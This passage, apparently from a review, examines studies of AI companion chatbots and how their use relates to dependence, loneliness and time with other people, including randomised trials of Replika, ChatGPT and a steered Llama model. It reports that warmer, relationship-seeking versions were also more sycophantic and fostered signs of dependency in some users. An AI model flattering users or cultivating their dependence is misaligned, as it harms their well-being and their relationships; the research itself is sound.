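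*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from teenagers. The posters described companions as comforting and useful for rehearsing relationships, but also said they caused trouble at school and with friends. Some felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. The posts don't show how often each outcome occurs, partly because the researchers told the model to look especially for passages about dependence and difficulty stopping.

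Neither study measured its posters' self-control or emotion regulation, so we can't tell whether someone who relapses three times has weak self-control in general or, like Ines, can keep almost any resolution except this one.

### Why hours of use don't measure loss of control

A person can spend many hours with a chatbot without struggling to limit their use. Researchers often want to treat time spent as a sign of trouble anyway, because companies can record it automatically. Suppose Leila plans to spend two hours on Saturday writing a story with her companion and stops after an hour and fifty minutes. Jonas has promised himself a day without his and uses it for forty minutes. Only Jonas has lost control of his use, although he spent less time than Leila.

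In the study by Suh and colleagues, frequency of use correlated at 0.44 with problematic use, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. Frequent use is therefore a reason to ask further questions, but it isn't enough to identify problematic use. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people in which problematic use statistically accounted for a link between longer chatbot sessions and loneliness, which suggests that long sessions may matter less when people can control them. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* measures daily use separately from dependence and warns that even a high dependence score doesn't necessarily mean addiction or harm. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* recommends that researchers identify what form older people's reliance takes.

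### When the scale contains the answer

Questionnaires about dependence avoid the problem with hours, but they have another. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies, found that many of them combine different things in a single score. One questionnaire combined difficulty stopping ChatGPT use, seeing ChatGPT as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. A person could agree with the last of these simply because ChatGPT is useful. Researchers have adapted other scales from questionnaires about smartphones, social media and fast food. According to the review, such scales tend to assume that problematic AI use works like other addictions, which researchers need to test.

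Mixed scores are especially troublesome in research on self-regulation. Two of the six statements in the dependence scale that Liu and colleagues used are about control over use, and another is about needing the companion for emotional stability. If researchers correlate such a scale with a questionnaire about self-control or emotion regulation, they are partly asking people the same question twice, once about life in general and once about the chatbot.

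An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the answers to any two of the six statements correlate at 0.5. A self-control questionnaire correlates at −0.4 with each of the two statements about control and at zero with the other four. To find its correlation with the total score, we add up its correlations with the six statements and divide by the standard deviation of the total:

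correlation = (2 × −0.4) / √(6 + 30 × 0.5) ≈ −0.17

This correlation is slightly stronger than the one Besalti found between self-control and ChatGPT use. In this example, self-control has nothing to do with feeling understood by the companion or needing it for stability, but a researcher might conclude from this result that self-control protects people from emotional dependence. The correlation would still show that people who struggle to control themselves in general also struggle with chatbots, but that is much less surprising.

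Analysing the statements about control separately doesn't always solve the problem. Liu and colleagues divided their six statements into one group about loss of control and distress and another about emotional reliance. The division did not improve the model, and the estimated correlation between the two groups was 0.9998. Losing control and relying on a companion for comfort may nearly always go together among companion users, or people who agree with one statement about being too involved with a chatbot may tend to agree with them all. Either way, researchers can't use this scale to distinguish Jonas from Ines.

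Researchers could measure behaviour by asking users each morning how long they intend to spend with the companion and comparing their answers with the app's records. Jonas would regularly spend longer than he intended, but Ines might not, because she intends to open the app whenever she is upset. To detect her difficulty, researchers would have to see how she copes with a bad evening when the companion is unavailable.

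## Loneliness and social ties: adding to relationships or replacing them

Researchers use the term "displacement" when time or closeness with a chatbot replaces time or closeness with people. Suppose Jonas spends an hour at midnight talking to an AI companion. He may lose some sleep, but he loses more if talking to it replaces his Sunday calls. If he would otherwise have spent the hour lying awake alone, the chatbot hasn't replaced any time with people and may have given him some company.

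What an AI companion replaces may depend on the social life its user already has. Researchers measure that social life by loneliness, the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, and by social network, the set of people one can turn to. The two measures don't always agree, since a man with five children can still be lonely.

### The rich-get-richer argument

In the 1990s, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues studied families who were going online for the first time. They reported in 1998 that heavier internet users talked less with their families and became lonelier. When they followed up with the same people later, most of these effects had faded.

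Kraut's group also followed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, and reported in 2002 that internet use was good for them on average. But heavier internet use went with decreasing loneliness among extraverts and increasing loneliness among introverts. People with more support from friends and family also did better. This is the rich-get-richer pattern, and for loneliness it was a crossover, with the two groups changing in opposite directions.

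The pattern may not carry over to AI companions. An extravert who went online in 1998 could write to a dozen friends, so existing friendships made the internet more useful. People talk to a companion itself, not to their friends through it, so having more friends doesn't make it better company.

### Substitution and social deskilling

In a 2026 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, Qiyang Zhang, Renwen Zhang and Nan Liu offer a different reason to expect inequality. They argue that people with good relationships use AI companions to supplement those relationships, while isolated people use companions as a substitute. Leila used hers as a supplement when she practised a talk and then called her sister. Substitution, they say, erodes social skills, which is known as social deskilling.

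The third premise is plausible because people keep up social skills by using them. Jonas has to notice when his friends change the subject, take offence or have a bad week. He doesn't have to do this with his companion. If he talks only to the companion for a year, he may find his friends harder work, which would give him another reason to stay with the companion. The gap between him and Leila would then grow even if both started with the same app.

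The paper also uses the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which every layer of protection has holes and harm gets through when the holes line up. Jonas could be protected by friends who call when he goes quiet, by his own sense that he has been indoors too long, or by a companion that asks about his friends. An isolated person doesn't have those friends, so one layer is missing from the start.

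This is a framework, not a new experiment, so its premises need evidence from elsewhere. Even if all three are true, it doesn't follow that isolated people end up worse off. Suppose a chatbot's company adds five points to an isolated user's well-being and lost skills take away three, for a net gain of two. If a well-connected user gains six, inequality grows even though both users are better off.

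### Who looks for company in a chatbot

If isolated people use companions as substitutes for relationships, they should at least be more likely to use chatbots for company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, including Kraut, tested this in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025). They surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Participants reported how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters, and 237 of them also donated chat histories. An earlier version of the paper was titled *The Rise of AI Companions*.

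People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Across the whole sample, 12% gave this reason, and the likelihood was about three percentage points higher for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller. People with smaller networks also disclosed more to chatbots, but did not use them more intensively overall.

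The 12% figure probably understates how many people get company from chatbots. When participants described their favourite chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". So did nearly half of those whose main reason for using chatbots wasn't companionship. Emotional or social support came up in 80% of the donated chat sessions. The size of people's social networks was only weakly related to how they described the chatbot, and the evidence for that link was borderline.

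Isolated people seek company from chatbots slightly more than others do, but many well-connected people seek it too. To tell whether a chatbot is replacing someone's other relationships, researchers need to know what happened to those relationships, not just that the person seeks its company.

### Whether network size changes the result

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Among people who used chatbots equally intensively, those who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a point lower than the rest. More intensive use, however, was associated with higher well-being.

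The researchers also tested whether network size moderates these links. The table applies the moderation equation to their coefficients to show the difference in well-being associated with using chatbots mainly for companionship, and with using them one standard deviation more intensively. "Small" and "large" networks are one standard deviation below and above the average.

| | Small network | Average network | Large network | Reaches zero at |
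|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship as main use | −0.29 | −0.22 | −0.15 | 3.1 standard deviations above average |
| More intensive use | +0.36 | +0.25 | +0.14 | 2.3 standard deviations above average |

(The link with companionship is weaker here than half a point because this model takes network size into account and leaves out intensity.)

The companionship row leans towards the rich-get-richer pattern, since well-connected people seem to lose less. But the interaction behind it is 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.28, so there may be no moderation. A Bayesian comparison favoured the model without an interaction by a factor of about 6.5. The crossing point of 3.1 standard deviations is at the very top of the network scale, so these estimates give no reason to think companionship use harms isolated people and helps well-connected ones.

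The row for intensive use shows a clearer interaction (−0.11) in the opposite direction. Intensive use is associated with a larger well-being advantage among people with small networks, as the compensation hypothesis would predict. Zhang and colleagues instead take the same number to mean that friends and family matter less for the well-being of people who use chatbots intensively, which could mean that heavy use weakens the benefits of human company. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, because an interaction between two variables doesn't show which one is changing the effect of the other.

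Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intensive chatbot use by people with small networks went with poor well-being. The coefficients don't support attributing this to intensity. People with small networks have lower well-being than an average user, but the gap is smaller for those who use chatbots intensively (about 0.15 points) than for those who use them lightly (about 0.87 points).

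That doesn't establish that intensive use helps them. The intensity scale includes questions about how emotionally connected users feel to chatbots and how well chatbots fit into their daily lives, and cheerful people may give more favourable answers to everything. The well-being measure also includes loneliness and social support, so it was bound to be related to network size.

### Sorting users into types

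Describing companion users as supplementers or substituters suggests that they come in types. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, looked for such types among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. They also built a model that accounts for about half of the variation in the users' loneliness.

Most of that half comes from personality and social networks, which were related to loneliness long before AI companions existed, and little comes from chatbot use. Loneliness was 0.36 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), and 0.32 lower for the same increase in the size of a person's social network. The corresponding increase was 0.17 for problematic chatbot use and only 0.06 for the length of chatbot sessions, which could be due to chance.

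The indirect link between session length and loneliness through problematic use was tiny: one standard deviation of extra session length went with 0.018 standard deviations more loneliness. All the indirect links the researchers tested, added together, were not statistically significant. Lonely people may also be more likely to find it hard to stop.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found one moderator of the link between session length and loneliness: how much people liked the company of someone close to them. For people who liked it more than average, longer chatbot sessions went with slightly more loneliness. The link disappeared among people who liked it about one standard deviation less than average, and may have reversed below that. This is the opposite of a rich-get-richer pattern, because longer sessions seemed worse for people who had a relationship they valued. But the result barely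 reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) in an exploratory analysis with many variables, so it needs replication.

The researchers then used a computer method that groups similar people together, and chose a solution with seven profiles.

| Profile | Share of users | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | average | low |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | high | below average |
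| Lonely light users | 15% | average | high |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | average | high |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | average to low | low |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | average frequency, short sessions | high |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | minimal | average |

Fulfilled dependent users and lonely moderate users both scored high on problematic use, but the lonely moderate users were much lonelier. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes describe these as dramatically different outcomes. However, they measured loneliness only once, so the two groups may have differed just as much before they started using Replika.

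The profiles also overlap heavily. A silhouette score measures whether people are closer to their own group than to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average here was −0.04, so a typical user would fit about as well in a neighbouring group. A grouping method will produce seven groups if researchers ask for seven, whether or not seven kinds of people exist.

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five profiles. Three-quarters of them used a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The sorting was based on five measures of the relationship, including how close users felt to the AI, how useful they found it and how far they thought it could have feelings. The profiles formed a single gradient, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds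 did not value its usefulness any less.

People with closer bonds to a chatbot felt much more cared for and connected, but the profiles differed only weakly in loneliness. As Sahandi and Banks point out, the seven profiles in the earlier study were partly based on loneliness, so they were bound to differ in it. When researchers sort people without using loneliness, the kind of relationship someone has with a chatbot is only weakly related to how lonely they are.

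### Time with other people

The most direct way to study displacement is to ask users about it. In *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, Xiao (2026) surveyed 843 companion users aged 18 to 29, who rated statements about displacement, such as that chatting with AI had led them to arrange fewer in-person meetings. Heavier users agreed more with these statements, and people who agreed more were lonelier. Reported displacement accounted for about a third of the link between companion use and loneliness.

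But people are not always good judges of why they see less of their friends. Xiao also asked how often participants met friends or family face to face. Those who reported more displacement met them less often, but the correlation was weak (−0.19), as was the correlation between companion use and face-to-face contact (−0.11). Some participants may have blamed the chatbot for evenings they would have spent alone anyway. The statements about displacement also mention chatting with AI, so frequent users were more likely to agree with them.

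The link between displacement and loneliness was clear only among people who define themselves at least moderately through their close relationships. A missed dinner may matter more to someone who thinks of himself mainly as a brother and a friend. Displacement didn't seem to benefit anyone, so the difference is in the size of the harm.

The Character.AI researchers surveyed 1,182 users and then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them, and they used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. People can therefore come to use chatbots for companionship without having sought it.

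People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to use them heavily a year later, and heavy users at that point had slightly lower well-being. These indirect links between early use and later well-being were tiny, between −0.02 and −0.03 standard deviations. Early use had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later use.

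To test whether chatbots replace time with people, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much time they spent with others in person. Those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with people (−0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being (a link of about 0.15). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of roughly −0.02. The researchers conclude that less time with people mainly explains heavy users' lower well-being. Their figures suggest a smaller role, because the remaining direct link between chatbot use and well-being was −0.06, about three times as large as the indirect link, though not statistically significant.

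Time with people was also measured only at the second survey, so the study can't show that it fell. Suppose Jonas's two friends moved abroad in March. By September he would see fewer people, chat more and feel worse, without the companion causing any of it. In addition, 63% of the participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who did return had started with lower well-being and less intensive use. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but that can't fully replace the missing answers.

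If displacement does occur, it affects more than the user because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, human relationships are reciprocal. When Jonas stops calling on Sundays, two people who don't use an AI companion also lose a call. A study that measures only users would miss this loss.

None of this tests the premise that using a companion weakens social skills. To test it, researchers would have to measure how well people handle a disagreement or a conversation with a stranger before and after months of using a companion. Spending less time with people might weaken these skills, but someone can also see fewer people for a year without losing them.

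### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

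The researchers measured loneliness in two ways. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. Hedrih reports that people who felt more isolated on this measure used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. The second was a broader and more stable measure of social connection. Less connected people also went on to use chatbots more, but more use did not predict less connection.

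The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, which depends on one question. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the second finding the "more surprising and important" one, but she and Folk urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The two measures may differ because feelings of isolation respond faster than friendships do, or the result for the single question may not hold up.

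Average chatbot use did not change significantly over the year. If loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, the effect must be weak for most people, or other parts of their lives must interrupt it. A few people could still be getting lonelier and using chatbots more without noticeably changing the average.

Two other studies that followed people over time give mixed results. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. People who used ChatGPT for advice and other social purposes were lonelier and had lower well-being at a given time, but their use did not predict later changes in well-being through loneliness. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compared how people's language changed after they started using companions with how it changed among similar people who didn't. Companion users wrote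 more about other people, but also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. This method accounts for trends that affect both groups, but not for a crisis that leads someone to download a companion.

### How far repeated surveys can settle direction

Repeated surveys help rule out reverse causation, because loneliness in June can't have caused chatbot use the previous February. But a lasting trait can cause both, and adjusting for earlier loneliness doesn't fully remove the trait's influence.

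Suppose that shyness makes people lonelier and also fonder of chatbots, that it never changes, and that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Each survey score consists of shyness plus an equal amount of random noise, such as a bad week or a careless answer. If shyness and noise each have a variance of 1, every score has a variance of 2, and any two scores have a covariance of 1. A researcher now predicts loneliness in June from loneliness in February (with coefficient b) and chatbot use in February (with coefficient c). The best-fitting coefficients satisfy two equations:

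2b + c = 1

b + 2c = 1

The solution is b = c = 1/3, so chatbot use seems to predict later loneliness as well as earlier loneliness does, even though it has no effect. This is because one noisy loneliness score measures shyness imperfectly, and chatbot use gives more information about shyness.

With three or more surveys, researchers can compare each person with their own average instead of with other people. They can check whether Jonas is lonelier than usual after months when he chatted more than usual. Since his shyness is the same throughout, it can't explain the difference. Folk and Dunn report that increases in use predicted increases in isolation, so lasting differences between people are a less likely explanation for their result. The Character.AI follow-up had only two surveys, so it can't separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people in this way.

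Temporary events could still cause both chatbot use and later isolation. An illness, for example, might keep someone at home with a chatbot in spring and leave them isolated by summer. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves, new relationships and new babies, and found that none of them led to more chatbot use, which rules out some explanations of this kind. Surveys four months apart would also miss short effects, such as a companion cheering someone up for an evening, and slow ones, such as skills fading over five years.

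Even a perfect estimate of direction would average over users, so researchers also need to test whether the effect depends on a trait measured in the first survey. Zhang and colleagues say future studies should test loneliness, offline support and attachment style. A more direct method would be to randomly assign people to use a companion or give one up.

### Evidence that lonely people gain more

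Some findings fit compensation better than the rich-get-richer pattern. In a large survey of Japanese adults, described by Liu and colleagues in their study of companion users in China, companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. In the therapy chatbot trial by Shoshani and colleagues, lonelier students also gained more.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* covers 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou, 168 of whom had used AI for company in the previous three months. The users had smaller human social networks but were less lonely than the non-users. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, the difference was about 1.2 points for people with networks of average size, after adjustment for factors such as health, income, living alone and a recent bereavement.

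The difference depended on how many people someone could turn to, which the researchers scored from 0 to 30. If N is this score, their coefficients give:

difference in loneliness = −1.175 + 0.587 × (N − 15.7)/5

At a social-ties score of 12, users were 1.6 points less lonely than non-users, and at 20 they were 0.7 points less lonely. The difference would reach zero at 25.7, close to the top of the range the researchers plotted. So the people with the fewest ties had the largest apparent benefit, and there is no good evidence that the best-connected people were worse off with AI.

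Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because people with strong networks were less lonely to begin with and had less room to improve. The users were also better educated and more confident with smartphones than the non-users. The researchers adjusted for both, but people who learn to use a new app at 75 may be more outgoing in ways that no one measured. People were surveyed only once, so the results can't show that anyone became less lonely.

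Among the 168 users in the same survey, those who depended more on AI emotionally were lonelier. Each additional point of dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even among people who used AI equally often and had similar networks.

### How both findings can hold

One of the two findings from Guangzhou compares people who use AI for company with people who don't, and the other compares users with each other. A group can be less lonely on average and still contain some very lonely people.

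A rough calculation combines them. The average user scored 2.69 for dependence. Treating that person as typical, and assuming an average network, a user with a dependence score of D differs from a comparable non-user by about:

−1.175 + 0.752 × (D − 2.69)

A user who scores 2 would be about 1.7 points less lonely than a comparable non-user, and one who scores 4 would be about 0.2 points less lonely. Above 4.25, users would be lonelier than non-users. Few people score that high, and the calculation combines two separate models, so the exact threshold is unreliable.

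Dependence isn't a moderator in Kraemer's sense, even though this finding looks like a crossover, because nobody can depend on a chatbot before using one. Loneliness may have led some people to depend on AI, or dependence may have kept them from seeing others. The finding doesn't show in advance who should avoid a companion.

The choice of comparison also helps to reconcile the Guangzhou findings with those from Character.AI, where people who wanted companionship had lower well-being. The Character.AI researchers compared them with people who used the same site for fun or out of curiosity, and the sample included no non-users. People who use a chatbot for company may therefore be worse off than those other users but still better off than they would be without it. The people in the two studies also lead different lives. Most of the Character.AI users were under 36, and at that age an evening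 at home may replace an evening out. An 80-year-old widow who finds stairs difficult may not have been going out anyway.

Timing may explain other disagreements. De Freitas cites research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. A user could feel less lonely that evening and still be more isolated months later if the relief led them to stop calling other people.

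Loneliness could also raise the chances of both benefit and harm. A lonely person has more to gain from company, and for the same reason may find it harder to do without. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives weak evidence that satisfaction and dependence are more closely linked among lonelier users. Suppose that half of a group of lonely users gain six points and the other half lose four, while everyone in a less lonely group gains one. Both groups gain one point on average, so a test for moderation would find no difference between them, even though the companion harmed people only in the lonely group. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how widely outcomes vary within each group, then look for what distinguishes the lonely people who gain from those who lose.

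## Randomised trials of companions and general assistants

It is hard to tell from surveys whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people are more likely to use chatbots. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance, for example to a companion or a word game. The two groups should then start out alike in shyness, attachment style and everything else, measured or not, so a later difference between them is due to the assignment or to chance.

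This protection covers only what the researchers assigned. People in a trial still choose how long to chat, and they can still drop out.

### Relief compared with what?

De Freitas and his colleagues tested whether talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness in the moment. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief continued through a week of daily use but did not build up from session to session. De Freitas attributes the relief mainly to users feeling heard. His summary of these experiments reports no effect sizes and no test of who benefited most.

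He also describes a trial by Li, Folk and colleagues in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 52 students in Singapore spent five days chatting with GPT-4o as a friend and five days writing a journal, in random order. The students reported higher self-esteem after journaling than after chatting. The researchers didn't measure self-esteem before the experiment, so journaling may have raised it or chatting may have lowered it. They recruited 86 students, but 34 missed the briefing, withdrew or didn't follow the instructions.

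The apparent benefit of a companion therefore depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. Jonas stopped ringing two friends, so the relevant comparison for him is with a person, while for someone who would otherwise watch videos alone it is with YouTube. A trial that gives everyone in the control group the same activity removes this difference between users, even though the difference may be one of the main reasons companions affect them differently.

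### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, 155 remained. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale covering friendships, belonging and support) or how much they thought the activity had helped or harmed their relationships.

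People with Replika reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but not after three. This could mean the companion made people want more contact with others, or it could mean it left them needier. The questions covered only whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment.

The researchers also tested whether vulnerable people were affected more. They used five measures from the first day, including loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions, to sort the 78 Replika users into a vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47. The two groups did not differ significantly in the size of the impact they reported.

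But this test could not have found a crossover interaction. Participants rated the impact from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the researchers used each rating's distance from the neutral rating of 4, so ratings of 2 and 6 both scored 2. If Replika had harmed every vulnerable user and helped every other user by the same amount, the two groups would have had identical scores. The researchers also ran the test separately among Replika users and word-game players, instead of testing whether vulnerability changed the difference between the two activities.

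Another analysis did use the direction of the ratings. People who saw Replika as more human-like said that it had helped their relationships more, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. But how human-like they found it was unrelated to their social health scores. Either the companion had effects that the social health scale didn't detect, or people who liked it credited it with changes that hadn't happened.

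### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

Guingrich and Graziano compared having a companion with not having one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave every participant a chatbot and varied how strongly it encouraged a bond (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings they could alter. They trained a steering vector, a pattern that makes replies warmer and more personal when added to the long lists of numbers the model uses to represent text, and colder and more formal when subtracted. They used five strengths, from −1 to +1. At the warm end, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and interest in the user, and claimed experiences of its own. In tests of the model, warmer settings also made it more sycophantic, so the trial varied warmth and sycophancy together.

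Of 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

On scales from 0 to 100, people with a relationship-seeking version rated it 7.4 points more engaging than did people with a relationship-avoiding version. They also felt 10.3 points better understood, were 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. The engagement gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects on most of these measures, and the warmest put some people off.

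None of this led to a detectable difference in well-being. The effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connections, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics.

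That last result doesn't mean that personal conversations were worse for people than none. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session, and a month later their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed personal matters for four weeks. People who had discussed politics did better than both groups. The comparison with the one-session group is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to it, but it suggests that personal conversations may have taken the place of something more useful.

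Kirk and colleagues also looked for different kinds of user by estimating whether each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it rose or fell over the month.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23% who liked the chatbot less but missed it more as showing signs of dependency. Relationship-seeking versions led to about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

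These groups describe how people changed during the trial, so nobody could have used them on the first day to warn Jonas or reassure Leila. The main analysis counts only the direction of each change, so someone whose liking barely fell and whose sadness barely rose belongs to the 23%. A person can also miss a chatbot without becoming lonelier or more depressed.

The trial's researchers did make one classification in advance, sorting people into sceptics and enthusiasts by their attitudes to AI. They used this to check that their average estimates were robust, but did not report whether the two groups responded differently.

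### What people chose in the MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). All participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

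The conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. But whichever condition they were in, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with others, and reported more dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano point out that these links were small, with no coefficient above 0.06 in size.

Only the first finding comes from random assignment. Suppose Jonas, a participant in the trial, quarrels with a friend in the second week and spends his evenings chatting with ChatGPT. At the end of the month he is both a heavy user and lonely. Random assignment spreads people like Jonas evenly across the nine conditions, but they still chat the most within each condition. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for forty, then compare the two groups as assigned, including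 anyone who ignored the instruction.

An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025), reported that voice appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that these advantages shrank at high levels of use. The revised version no longer reports significant effects of the conditions. A comparison among heavy users would have been hard to interpret anyway. If an engaging voice leads more people to chat for an hour, the heavy users in the voice group are a different mix of people from those in the text group, and the comparison is no longer randomised.

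The earlier version also reported that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others, measured with the Adult Attachment Scale questionnaire, tended to be lonelier at the end of the trial, as did people who avoid their own emotions. Those who had used companion chatbots before the trial tended to become more emotionally dependent. The attachment result doesn't single out people who fear rejection, because a general tendency to become attached is not the same as attachment anxiety.

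In the revised version, Fang and colleagues emphasise trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it, both of which were associated with more dependence and problematic use. These feelings can grow during a month of conversations, so they are harder to treat as traits that participants already had when the trial began.

It is tempting to conclude that ChatGPT makes people with strong attachment tendencies lonelier. But the moderation equation, Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂M + b₃TM, shows why this trial can't establish that. Everyone had a chatbot, so T is always 1, and the equation becomes:

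Y = (b₀ + b₁) + (b₂ + b₃)M

Researchers can estimate only the sum of b₂ and b₃ from these data. If b₃ is zero, the gap in loneliness between people with strong and weak attachment tendencies would have been just as large after a month without ChatGPT. To estimate the two coefficients separately, researchers would need a group with no chatbot. They could use the existing data to test the narrower question of whether attachment tendency changes the effect of voice compared with text.

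### Two weeks without AI

Trials can also create a group without a chatbot by asking existing users to stop using one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services.

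Most participants were using ChatGPT for work and everyday tasks, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Yet the people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). They also reported seeing more people in person, by 0.18 standard deviations. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

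Some participants said they had asked family members for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. If this explains the result, a chatbot can displace contact with other people even when users don't treat it as a friend, because they ask it practical questions they would otherwise have asked someone they know.

The effect is small, and some features of the trial could have influenced it. Those who kept to the two-week ban earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day ban. Participants also knew which group they were in, and may have made plans to fill the time. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), but correcting for this gave similar estimates.

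The trial also probably missed some of the users who depend on AI most, because participants had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week, and a person who panics without ChatGPT might refuse. Giving up a chatbot also isn't simply the reverse of starting to use one. Ines might feel worse for a fortnight without her companion even if she would have been better off never downloading it.

Zhao and colleagues tested two moderators of the effect on loneliness. The time people usually spent with AI each day made no detectable difference (an interaction of 0.002, p = 0.97). If long hours cause loneliness, heavy users should benefit most from stopping, so this is some evidence against reading the MIT and OpenAI results as harm from heavy use. It isn't strong evidence, because the two trials involved different kinds of conversation and a modest interaction could have gone undetected. The second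 moderator, how long people had had a ChatGPT account, did make a difference.

### What a null average can hide

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the average effect of the chatbot's relationship-seeking on emotional health was almost exactly zero. This could mean that it affected nobody's emotional health, but the average would also be zero if half the participants gained 0.2 standard deviations and the other half lost 0.2, or if nine in ten gained 0.05 and the tenth lost 0.45. A narrow confidence interval doesn't distinguish these cases, because it shows only how precisely the trial estimated the average.

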